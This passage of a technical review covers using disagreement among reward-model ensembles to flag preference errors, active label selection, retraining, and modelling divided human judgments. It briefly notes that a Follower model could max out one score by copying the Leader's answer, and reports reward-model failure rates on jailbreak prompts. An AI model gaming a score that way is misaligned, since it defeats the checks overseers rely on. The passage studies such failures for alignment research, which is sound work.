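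Closeness of the ensemble's average prediction to 50% detected errors better than variance did. Among 37,614 comparisons that the ensemble had never seen, the error rate was 47.5% for the 10% with average predictions closest to 50%, 40.6% for the 10% with the highest variance, and 39.7% for the 10% with the highest mutual information. But closeness to 50% would not have worked as the Follower's score in the game, because the Follower can see the Leader's answer. If it copies that answer word for word, every preference model predicts exactly 50% and the Follower gets the highest possible score. With variance or mutual information, a copy scores zero.

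### How well disagreement predicted errors

Formenti and colleagues took prompts and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, instead of human judges to choose the better answer in each pair. They used its choices to train the ensemble and later to determine which of the ensemble's predictions were wrong. They trained each preference model on about 10,000 comparisons, and no two models shared any prompts.

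On the 37,614 held-out comparisons, accuracy fell steadily as variance rose, from 92.0% in the tenth with the least disagreement to 59.4% in the tenth with the most. That last tenth contained about a sixth of all the errors. The AUROC was 0.670, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong prediction had higher variance than a randomly chosen correct one 67% of the time (chance is 50%).

The most contested comparison had a variance of 0.100, lower than the 0.162 in the earlier example of five split models. The models also made many of the same mistakes. Each was right about 75% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 90% of the time, but the ensemble's average prediction was right only 75.7% of the time.

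Training the two players increased disagreement. On 2,500 new prompts, the average variance rose from 0.0051 for the untrained pair, which Formenti and colleagues call the reference pair, to 0.0139 for the trained pair. The share of comparisons above the threshold rose from 10.0% to 33.7%. At a higher threshold, which only 1% of the reference pair's comparisons reached, the share for the trained pair was 11.2%.

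They then asked the oracle about 1,600 comparisons from each pair, eleven times per comparison, and averaged its answers. Confirmed errors above the threshold made up 4.4% of the reference pair's comparisons and 9.6% of the trained pair's. For clear errors only (ε = 0.3), the figures were 2.6% and 7.0%.

### More flagged errors and fewer errors overall

The same test also produced a contrary result. Across both sides of the threshold, the preference models were wrong about 34.3% of the reference pair's comparisons and only 19.4% of the trained pair's. The table converts these rates into counts, and the numbers above the threshold are estimates.

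| Out of 1,000 comparisons | Reference pair | Trained pair |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | about 100 | about 320 |
| Above the threshold and wrong | 44 | 96 |
| Below the threshold and wrong | 299 | 98 |
| Wrong in total | 343 | 194 |

Training roughly tripled the number of comparisons that reached the threshold and lowered the models' error rate on them from about 44% to 30%, so the number of errors above the threshold more than doubled, rising by 52. Errors below the threshold fell by much more, from 299 to 98, so total errors fell.

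Near-ties may explain why the reference pair had so many errors below the threshold. Both its answers came from the same small model, so they were probably often similar in quality. The preference models would then all predict close to 50%, with little variance, and their average could easily fall on the wrong side of 50%. Consistent with this, the preference models disagreed less about the reference pair's comparisons than about the held-out ones from UltraFeedback (mean variance 0.0051 against 0.0067), but were wrong more often (34.3% against 24.3%). The Follower has to write something really different from the Leader's answer to raise the variance, and many such comparisons are easier to get right. Formenti and colleagues don't test this explanation.

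For the same number of generated comparisons, the trained pair gives about twice as many flagged errors, but the reference pair gives more errors per human judgment. The second measure often matters more, because generating text costs less than having people judge it. If people judged 100 flagged comparisons from each pair, they would find about 44 errors from the reference pair and 30 from the trained pair. Even 100 of the reference pair's comparisons picked at random would contain about 34 errors, though many of those might be near-ties. When only clear errors count, the rates for flagged comparisons are closer, at roughly 26 per 100 for the reference pair and 22 for the trained pair. A stricter threshold generally raised the trained pair's rate. Still, a developer who wanted the most errors per judgment could generate a little over twice as many comparisons with the reference pair and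 flag those.

The best reason to train the players would be to find kinds of error that the reference pair would almost never produce, but the counts can't show whether training does this. The flag also caught only 49.2% of the trained pair's errors. On the rest, the models disagreed too little to reach the threshold.

The contested comparisons that Formenti and colleagues print are mostly about accuracy and following instructions. In one, the Follower correctly names the founder of a restaurant chain but adds an unsupported guess at what his first initial stands for. Another comes closer to a question about values. The prompt asks how many packs of cutlery contain 50 spoons. The Leader reaches the right answer, 5, through several lines of nonsense, while the Follower gives a short calculation that ends in the wrong answer, 17. People could reasonably differ about how much credit the Leader's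 answer deserves. None of the printed examples resembles the trolley case, as one would expect with prompts from a general-purpose dataset.

These results count an error whenever a preference model disagrees with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose judgments may differ from people's. Model and human judgments can differ widely. In the Adv-RM experiments, human judges confirmed 83% of the failures for Llama-Nemotron 70B, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. The error counts also leave out any mistake that DeepSeek-V4-Flash shares with the preference models.

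Formenti and colleagues also left out the last step of the loop, retraining the preference models on the errors they found. They say it is not yet established whether this would make the models more robust. The nearest evidence is Adv-RM's improvement after retraining, but that retraining used answers bad enough to label without asking anyone.

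## Human examination of flagged cases and retraining

Formenti and colleagues' experiment ended with a list of flagged comparisons. To correct the preference models, people have to judge those comparisons, and developers have to turn the judgments into training data. Mistakes at this stage can waste a well-chosen comparison or introduce a new error.

### What the person sees and may answer

Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then showed them pairs of short clips. Contractors could pick the better clip, mark the two as equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

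The amount of behaviour in each question matters too. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length, so Christiano and colleagues used the shortest clips in that proportional range. They suspected that short clips were why an agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level of the game Q*bert. *LEMUR* (2026), which trains simulated robots on the preferences of several teachers, reports that the amount of behaviour in each question mattered much more than which segments it contained. A person judging a flagged chatbot answer may likewise need to see the conversation before it.

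Instructions can change the result as well. Christiano and colleagues told people comparing clips of a four-legged robot called Ant to prefer those in which it was standing upright. Training on these judgments worked clearly better than training on comparisons that a program made from the task's true reward, apparently because the instruction gave the robot a useful intermediate goal. Anyone who uses the labels as evidence of what people value needs to know the instructions.

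Flagged cases are often harder to judge than ordinary ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that choosing questions only for their informativeness can produce unnatural ones, such as a comparison between a very bad trajectory and an irrelevant one. It also describes evidence that choosing by information gain leads to easier questions, because an answer carries more mutual information when the person is sure of it.

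*Efficient Exploration at Scale* prints some of the pairs of answers that its ensemble rated most and least contested. One prompt asked whether a comment about the water in lettuce and melons was positive or negative. The least contested pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most contested was "positive" and "Neutral." A person can easily see that the answers in the most contested pair differ on the sentiment. Another prompt asked for the main reason behind a 1933 American order on gold. Both answers in the most contested pair gave the same reason, but one added historical background and the other quoted the article. If someone preferred the answer with the quotation, the label would not record whether they favoured quotation, brevity or accuracy.

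People could also be asked for a one-line reason for their choice. The reason can't enter the Bradley-Terry formula, but it could help developers write a follow-up pair in which only accuracy differs. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* suggests that for complex answers, an AI could write the rationale and a person could check it. That would save effort, but a persuasive rationale might sway the person's judgment. Seeing the preference models' predictions might do the same, so people should probably answer before seeing them.

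### How an answer enters the data

Christiano and colleagues recorded each answer as a number μ, the share of the preference that goes to clip A. The loss for the comparison is then

−[μ log P + (1 − μ) log(1 − P)]

where P is the model's predicted probability that A wins. Training changes the score gap between A and B in proportion to μ − P. The table shows the effect when the model gives A an 82% chance.

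| Answer | μ | Push on A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 1 | +0.18 |
| They are equally good | 0.5 | −0.32 |
| B is better | 0 | −0.82 |
| Cannot compare | none | none, since the pair is left out |

An answer of "equal" can reduce disagreement between the models. If one model gives A a 95% chance of being preferred and another gives it 5%, the answer pushes both towards 50% with the same force. However, the loss doesn't show whether one person was indifferent or two people chose opposite answers, so developers who want to know have to keep the original answers.

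When a person answers "cannot compare", the pair is left out of the training data, so the models still disagree about it and the next search may well select it again. Developers need to keep a separate list of such pairs to prevent this. Leaving these pairs out also misrepresents people's judgments to the models. If people could not decide about half of the medical dilemmas they saw, the training data would contain only the other half, and the models might make confident predictions about dilemmas that people find impossible to decide.

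### Retraining

In Christiano and colleagues' ensemble of three networks, each network trained on a random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the comparisons, which the researchers used to check for overfitting. If only one answer addresses a rare dilemma, there is therefore about a 5% chance that none of the three networks trains on it. Asking a second person about the dilemma, or adding the answer to every sample, would reduce this risk.

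The policy changes as it trains, so people need to answer new questions throughout training. Christiano and colleagues asked many questions early and fewer later, halving the rate each time the elapsed training time doubled. When they instead asked all the questions at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, one resulting agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

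For language models, the main difficulty is the amount of computation retraining takes. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* compares two schedules. Under one, developers collect 25,600 labels, retrain the reward model and policy from their starting points on all the data so far, and repeat. Under the other, they update both models slightly after every 64 labels. More frequent updates work better, but retraining from the starting points every 64 labels would take too much computation, so the second schedule only adjusts the existing weights.

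Some systems also discard old labels. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by much of the same team, in which training used only the latest 3,200 comparisons. This is reasonable if similar questions keep arriving. But an answer about a rare dilemma would drop out after 100 batches, and the penalty that ties each head to its random starting weights could then make the heads' predictions diverge again. A loop meant to correct learned values should keep such answers permanently.

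### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop when the budget runs out. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours of work, or $36 at the American minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit. Labels on moral dilemmas would cost far more, because people should spend longer on each one than the three to five seconds an Atari label took.

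A better test is how often people's answers contradict the ensemble's average prediction. If this happens in 40 of the first 100 flagged cases and five of the latest 100, the current search is finding few new errors. To learn about errors outside the flagged cases, developers need people to judge randomly chosen cases. If people judge 100 random cases and contradict the models on none of them, the developers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases. Developers would learn little from either sample about a dilemma that occurs once in 10,000 cases.

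Performance may also level off before the models have learned everything they could from the labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed the flattening of their learning curves to the limited capacity of their small scoring networks. Developers can check for this by training larger networks on the same labels before deciding that more labels would not help.

### How selection skews the data

Suppose the models in an ensemble agree whenever the longer answer is more accurate and disagree when the shorter one is. Nearly all the flagged cases will then be pairs in which people prefer the shorter answer. A new reward model trained only on those cases could learn that shorter answers are better, which is wrong for most ordinary pairs.

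This need not happen with enough labels and a flexible enough model, because developers choose the pairs before they know the answers, and a model that learned to recognise accuracy would fit both contested and ordinary pairs. With few labels, networks tend to learn whatever simple rule fits. Adding the flagged cases to a large set of ordinary comparisons, as in Adv-RM's retraining step, greatly reduces the risk. The risk is highest when developers use a disagreement score to select every pair in the dataset.

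Choosing cases by disagreement also distorts estimates of how often the models are wrong. Suppose developers have 10,000 candidate comparisons and can afford 500 labels. They use 400 on the 1,000 most contested comparisons and 100 on a random sample of the other 9,000. On Formenti and colleagues' held-out comparisons, the ensemble was wrong about roughly 40% of the most contested tenth and 22% of the rest. At those rates, the developers would find 160 errors among the contested cases and 22 in the random sample. The error rate would be about 36% among the labelled cases, compared with about 24% across all 10,000.

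To correct this figure, the developers weight each label by the number of candidates it stands for. That is 1,000/400, or 2.5, for the contested cases and 9,000/100, or 90, for the others. The estimate becomes

(160 × 2.5 + 22 × 90) / 10,000 = 23.8%

About five sixths of the estimated errors are outside the contested tenth. The developers needed the random sample to learn this, because weighting cannot correct for kinds of cases that had no chance of being selected.

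The same weights can correct the training loss, but at a high price. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted labels that a weighted set is worth:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size of the 500 labels is about 123, because 100 of them carry 90% of the total weight. Full weighting would largely undo the decision to concentrate on contested cases. Capping the larger weight at 10 raises the effective sample size to 320 but leaves some of the skew toward contested cases. It makes sense to use the full weights for estimating error rates and less extreme ones for training.

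### Tests on simulated robots and games

Whether this effort is worthwhile depends on whether selecting comparisons by disagreement works better than selecting them at random. The mixed results that Christiano and colleagues reported in 2017 came from comparisons labeled by a program using the true reward, although people supplied the labels in the main experiments. They used 700 of these program-labeled comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those with the highest variance across three networks, which is a small ensemble for estimating variance.

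In the main experiments, human labels on the robot tasks ranged from half as efficient as the program's labels to equally efficient. On most of the Atari games, they did about as well or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues suggested that one cause was the contractors' uneven pace, which could concentrate labels in a narrow part of the game. Random selection reduces this clustering within a batch, while selection by variance can make it worse.

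Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) made a more systematic comparison in *B-Pref*, a benchmark with six simulated teachers. One teacher always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Of the other five, one answered partly at random, one made a mistake 10% of the time, one gave more weight to the end of a clip, one skipped pairs in which neither clip was good enough, and one called close pairs equal.

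In a task where a four-legged robot learns to walk, selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement or entropy beat random selection over ten runs. Choosing pairs to cover as many kinds of behaviour as possible did no better than random selection and took longer. When the simulated teacher could answer "equal", the uncertainty-based rules led to more of those answers than the other rules, but the robots trained with them still performed better. Lee, Smith and colleagues expected that this was because the pairs these rules selected were more informative. However, their simulated teachers could always tell when two clips were equal, while a tired person might guess.

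*Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used disagreement for all its experiments because it had most reliably produced the best policies in an earlier comparison. The advantage may depend on how many labels the models already have. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tested this on a simulated running robot, starting the ensemble with 25, 50 or 100 random comparisons. Disagreement beat random selection every time, but by the most with 50. The suggested explanation is that 25 comparisons are too few for the ensemble to estimate its disagreement well, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without active selection. *LEMUR* found that choosing the pairs with the highest entropy gave only a modest gain over random choice, which already provided most of the achievable performance.

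### Tests on language models

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested several selection rules on a small Google model, Gemini Nano. The model wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and a rule chose two of them to compare. A reward model, built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on human preferences, made the comparisons in place of people. Its choices were noisy, with only about a 62% chance of choosing the same answer both times when it compared the same pair twice.

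Infomax selects the pair of answers whose predicted win probability has the highest variance across ten heads. Double Thompson sampling picks a head at random and takes the answer it scores highest, then repeats this with other random heads until it gets a different answer. In a made-up example, six heads give answer A a 60% chance of beating B, and four give it 40%. All ten rank answer C below A, but five give C a 45% chance of beating A and five give it 5%. The variance is 0.04 for C against A and about 0.01 for A against B, so infomax selects C and A. Double Thompson sampling can select only A and B, because no head ranks C first.

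Infomax learned quickly at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which performed best. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many pairs to match what 30,000 randomly chosen pairs achieved. Dwaracherla and colleagues thought that infomax wasted labels on answers already known to be poor. Labels on C are wasted if the system simply returns the highest-scoring answer. But in a search for errors in learned values, it might be worth asking why half the heads rate C almost as highly as A while the other half rate it much lower.

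*Efficient Exploration at Scale* nevertheless used the highest-variance rule again in 2026, with a larger model (Gemma 9B) and 100 heads. It reports that training on fewer than 20,000 labels matched the performance of ordinary training on 200,000. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro produced the labels and judged the final answers.

The tenfold reduction in labels comes only partly from selection. Ordinary training collected all its labels on answers from the original model, while the new method updated its policy after every batch and collected labels on fresh answers. A fairer baseline updated just as often but picked two of the sixteen answers at random for labeling. The highest-variance rule beat this baseline too, but by less than it beat ordinary training. The claimed thousandfold reduction at a million labels is extrapolated from fitted curves.

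Melikidze and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in ActiveUltraFeedback, where a language model did the labelling. Infomax had no clear advantage over random selection. Double Thompson sampling, which had performed best in 2024, was worse than random selection for training both reward models and policies. It raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.224, compared with 0.278 for random selection, and the average on four other benchmarks by 0.023, compared with 0.046.

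A reversed version of the rule worked better. It picks the best answer according to one sample of plausible scores and the worst according to another, and it added 0.312 and 0.127. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by this rule or DeltaUCB did better than policies trained on 60,000 random ones.

One of their baselines used no judgments. It paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter language model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and always treated the larger model's answer as better. This raised the average on the four other benchmarks by 0.137, the most of any method, but worked poorly for training reward models. A large gain on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a policy has learned anything new about what people value.

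Melikidze and colleagues also mention a rival approach by Shen and colleagues (2025), who used information theory to choose comparisons for reward models. One standard measure of this kind, Fisher information, doesn't need an ensemble. If the two answers differ by d on some feature, a comparison provides information about the weight of that feature in proportion to

P(1 − P) × d²

where P is the predicted probability that the first answer wins. The measure favours close contests between answers that differ a lot. Like uncertainty sampling, it can't separate label noise from model uncertainty.

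### Choosing which prompts need a judge

The systems described above require one label for every prompt. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) instead uses disagreement to decide which prompts in a batch to label.

1. The current policy writes 20 answers.
2. Each member of an ensemble of reward models votes for the answer that it scores highest. The disagreement score is the entropy of the votes, which is zero if they all go to the same answer.
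3. The method splits the batch into a high group and a low group at the point that best separates their average scores.
4. For a prompt in the high group, a judge compares an answer favoured by one randomly chosen member with the answer whose standing against it is most uncertain.
5. For a prompt in the low group, the ensemble labels the pair about which its average prediction is most confident.

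The policy learns from both kinds of label, but the ensemble learns only from the judge's because Singhal and colleagues feared that it would otherwise reinforce its own mistakes. Before choosing pairs, the method also removes those with an average entropy above 0.6 (the maximum is 0.69). This removes pairs for which every member predicts close to an even chance but keeps those on which confident members disagree.

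The judge was a fixed reward model that always gave the same answer to the same question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with a separate AI judge, the results were close to or better than those of SEA, the best earlier method.

| Starting model | AERO's score | Labels used | SEA's score | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 15.3 | 31,500 | 14.2 | 45,300 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.7 | 27,300 | 11.5 | 45,300 |
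| Llama 3 8B (one run) | 44.4 | 18,300 | 44.4 | 27,300 |

To isolate the role of disagreement, Singhal and colleagues also sent the same share of prompts to the judge but picked them at random, keeping everything else the same. Over three runs with the smaller Llama model, selecting by disagreement gave a higher average win rate than random selection at every label budget they compared. This is good evidence that disagreement helps choose which prompts to send to a reliable judge when it can label only some of them.

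The design is risky when the goal is to find errors in learned values. No judge sees the prompts on which the ensemble mostly agrees, and the policy trains on the ensemble's verdicts there, including any that are wrong. No random sample of these prompts is checked for such errors. The split is also relative to each batch, so a prompt can go unjudged only because others in its batch are more contested. Sending even 5% of the low-disagreement prompts to people would provide a check with little extra work.

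### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in what the labels were for and where they came from. The table includes Gleave and Irving's null result, the only one here based on human labels.

| Study | Who gave the labels | Selection rule | Result against random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | A program with the true reward | Highest variance | Mixed, and worse on some tasks |
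| Lee, Smith and colleagues | Simulated teachers | Variance or entropy | Better on a walking task |
| Gleave and Irving | People | Highest variance | No significant difference |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | A reward model | Double Thompson sampling | Same performance with about a tenth of the labels |
| *Efficient Exploration at Scale* | A reward model | Highest variance | Better |
| Melikidze and colleagues | A language model | Double Thompson sampling | Worse |
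| Singhal and colleagues | A reward model | Entropy of the votes on each prompt | Better |

Double Thompson sampling did well when the labels were used to train a reward model that then picked the best of 100 answers. That task requires fine distinctions between good answers, and double Thompson sampling selects pairs that call for such distinctions. Melikidze and colleagues instead trained their policies directly on the selected pairs, and a policy learns little from a choice between two strong answers. But this depends on the training algorithm, since random selection and double Thompson sampling both performed well with two alternatives to their main algorithm, though only on large datasets.

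The highest-variance rule underperformed in the 2024 study but worked in the 2026 one, probably because the candidate answers came from different sources. In 2024, a fixed model kept producing poor answers, and infomax could keep selecting them for labeling. In 2026, the answers came from a policy that was improving, so there should have been fewer poor answers to waste labels on.

Label noise also matters. If a judge always gives consistent answers, like the one in AERO, every contested question is worth asking once. People are less consistent, and Gleave and Irving thought this kind of noise had hidden much of the model uncertainty in their data. The successes with simulated judges therefore may not carry over to people.

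None of these tests measures what a search for value misspecification is supposed to achieve. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* used 1,000 prompts for its final evaluation. A dilemma that comes up once in 10,000 prompts would probably be missing from that test, and even if it appeared, getting it right would change the win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A loop could therefore correct a serious error about such dilemmas and score no better than random selection. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to collect rare cases with trustworthy human answers and keep them out of both the search and the training.

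### Lowering the reward instead of asking

Developers can also respond to disagreement without asking anyone, by reducing the reward for doubtful actions:

adjusted reward = average predicted reward − k × standard deviation

Melikidze and colleagues cite work by Zhai and colleagues (2026) as an example of training that penalises uncertain rewards. Suppose three models give one action rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and all give another action 0.45. The first action has the higher average, 0.5, but subtracting half the standard deviation of its rewards lowers that to about 0.34, so training favours the second. Liang and colleagues instead added a bonus for disagreement to make a policy explore.

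A penalty takes effect immediately and requires no human time. If the models disagree about whether a plan is harmless, it is often sensible to avoid the plan until someone has checked it. But the penalty doesn't reduce the models' uncertainty, so the policy may avoid a good action indefinitely. In the example, people's answers might move the three predictions to 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7. The adjusted reward would rise to about 0.73, and the policy would take the action. If the answers moved the predictions down to about 0.1, the policy would avoid the action because people disapprove of it, and the models could generalize from those answers to similar cases.

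When every option is contested, a penalty for disagreement can also favor one option because of where developers set zero on the reward scale. Suppose the choice is between five lives and one, and "divert" scores two points above "stay" in the consequentialist model and two points below it in the deontologist model. Reward scores have no fixed zero, so developers could set "stay" to zero in both models. "Divert" then scores 2 and −2, the penalty applies only to "divert", and the policy chooses "stay". If developers set "divert" to zero, the penalty applies only to "stay", and the policy chooses "divert". The predictions about what people prefer are identical in both versions. A developer who uses a penalty therefore has to decide which action is the safe default, which is a value judgment.

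Penalising doubtful actions and asking people to judge them work well together if the policy avoids a doubtful action while people consider it, and the penalty shrinks after retraining. But a penalised policy soon stops producing doubtful actions. If the candidates for human judgment come only from that policy, people will no longer see the cases that most need their judgment. Developers can prevent this by adding every action rejected because of the penalty to the review queue, or by generating candidates with a separate model that has no penalty.

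## Disagreement that reflects people or unclear rules

Some flagged cases have no right label, although retraining on people's answers assumes that they all do. The judges may hold different values, as the consequentialist and the deontologist do. The request may be ambiguous, so that each answer is better on one reading. Or the judges may be applying written rules that conflict. If developers record a single label for such a case and retrain, the models will tend to agree on it, and the next search for disagreement will miss a question that people have not settled.

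### How one score hides two groups

If 60% of judges always prefer answer A and 40% always prefer answer B, a reward model trained on all their answers should give A a 60% chance. It would give the same figure if every judge found the answers nearly equal and chose A 60% of the time. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry formula can express division only by shrinking the gap between two scores. The model therefore scores two answers that sharply divide judges as if the judges found them nearly equal.

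An ensemble trained on random samples of these mixed labels won't reveal the dispute, but a separate model for each group will.

| Predicted chance that A is preferred | Two opposed groups | One kind of judge, who wavers |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on everyone | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model trained on the first group | near 1 | 0.6 |
| Model trained on the second group | near 0 | 0.6 |
| Variance between the two group models | about 0.25 | 0 |

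Developers can do this only if they record who made each judgment and group the judges by traits that affect their judgments. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

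They then fine-tuned language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. These models write answers rather than predict preferences, but developers could train preference models on the same ratings.

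Judges within each of these groups still disagreed a lot. Agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A model of what liberals prefer would therefore hide disagreement among liberals.

### Distributional preference learning

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's answer but isn't part of the model's input, such as the judge's identity, the instructions the judge was following or the day of the week.

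Given unlimited comparisons drawn evenly from all pairs, a standard reward model provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average chance of beating the others. The results can go against the majority. Suppose 60% of judges rank A first, then B, then C, and the other 40% rank B first, then C, then A. A beats each rival 60% of the time, for an average of 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore puts B on top, although most judges prefer A to B. Without C, it would put A on top.

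When an AI proposes the candidates, it can therefore affect which side wins a dispute among people. Judges can also affect the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% group pretends to rank C above B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins.

Borda count also does not reflect how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students about college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users are 80% of the total and each loses one unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while each of the others gains ten. Mentioning the grant helps by 1.2 units on average but loses 80% of comparisons, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit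 from comparisons alone, however many are collected.

Their alternative, distributional preference learning (DPL), predicts a spread of scores for each answer. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The other version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. Training raises the probability that both versions give to the judges' actual choices. With more data, the members of an ensemble should converge, but the spread of a DPL model's scores should remain if the judges really disagree.

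The main experiment used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Judges had compared half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and Siththaranjan and colleagues gave the model no information about which half a pair came from. To detect the hidden split, they calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers account for. In the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the two combined. In the fixed-score version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Although r² was lowest on the combined data in both versions, it has no natural cutoff for identifying mixed data, since the fixed-score version also produced 0.53 on the harmlessness half alone.

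The models were also tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model failed if it scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The risk-averse results rank answers by the 1st percentile of the predicted scores instead of the mean.

| Model | Training data | Failures on jailbreaks | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
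| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and variance | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, fixed scores | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, risk-averse | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Suppose a harmful answer's scores vary widely because it is helpful but dangerous, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The safe answer's scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is about −3.7, compared with about −0.7 for the safe answer.

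Without the risk-averse ranking, both versions of DPL failed more often than the standard model trained on the same data, so detecting the split was useful only once the researchers had decided how to act on it. Their rule is cautious, which makes sense for jailbreaks, but in a dispute about values it would give something close to a veto to whichever side objects most strongly. The experiment also used an unusually clean split between two sets of instructions, and Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the scores.

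The size of the spread is also partly arbitrary. Fang and colleagues note that multiplying every μ and σ by ten leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The rescaling doesn't affect r² or the ranking by percentile within one model, but it makes spreads from different models hard to compare. To address this, they also ask whether each individual answer clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If the bars are one unit apart and an answer has a 60% chance of clearing the low bar and a 40% chance of clearing the high one, σ must be about 2. If the chances are 84% and 50%, σ is about 1. Fang and colleagues generated these extra labels with other reward models and language-model judges, so the spread may not match how much people differ.

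### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators judged each comparison. Setting aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators took opposite sides on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Some pairs had more than one cause.

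| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

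Most of these disputes are about style, and few resemble the trolley case. Many of the disputes that aren't about style arose because the request had two reasonable readings. For example, when a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one answer described the database program in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then tested whether reward models' predictions reflect such divisions. Standard models predicted about as strong a preference on divided pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when trained on every annotator's answer instead of the majority answer. When the researchers used small predicted preferences to identify strongly divided pairs, the standard models had AUROC scores between 0.40 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance.

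Training with the original DPL loss raised this to 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2. But the resulting model picked the preferred answer only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 66% and 68% for a standard model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues modified the method to learn from ties and from the difference between slight and strong preferences. Their version scored 0.62 and 0.58 without losing accuracy. A model that predicted how annotators would distribute their ratings from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Even the best of these models would miss many divided pairs.

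The 60% prediction in the two-group example is therefore optimistic. When each pair has only a few answers, a real reward model may predict a strong preference even where people are evenly split. The study did not test whether ensemble members would disagree on such pairs.

Using a language model in place of human judges doesn't solve the problem. On MultiPref, one such judge declared a winner for 73.8% of the pairs that divided annotators and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. When annotators were split between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, it chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A loop that relied on this judge would record a clear label for most divided cases, and its labels would lean towards compliance when annotators were split over a refusal.

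The choice of human judges also affects the labels. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares MultiPref's crowdworkers with its domain experts and reports large differences in their labels on individual pairs, although both groups' labels put the tested models in the same order. Developers who look only at the overall ranking would miss these differences, which can affect retraining on flagged cases because it depends on the individual labels.

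### Finding conflicts in written rules

Developers increasingly train language models on written specifications of principles and rules for their behaviour. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for faults in such a document by looking for requests that different models answer differently. Because they compared the models' responses rather than the predictions of preference models, their results bear on whether disagreement can expose unclear rules, but don't show how well an ensemble of preference models would do it.

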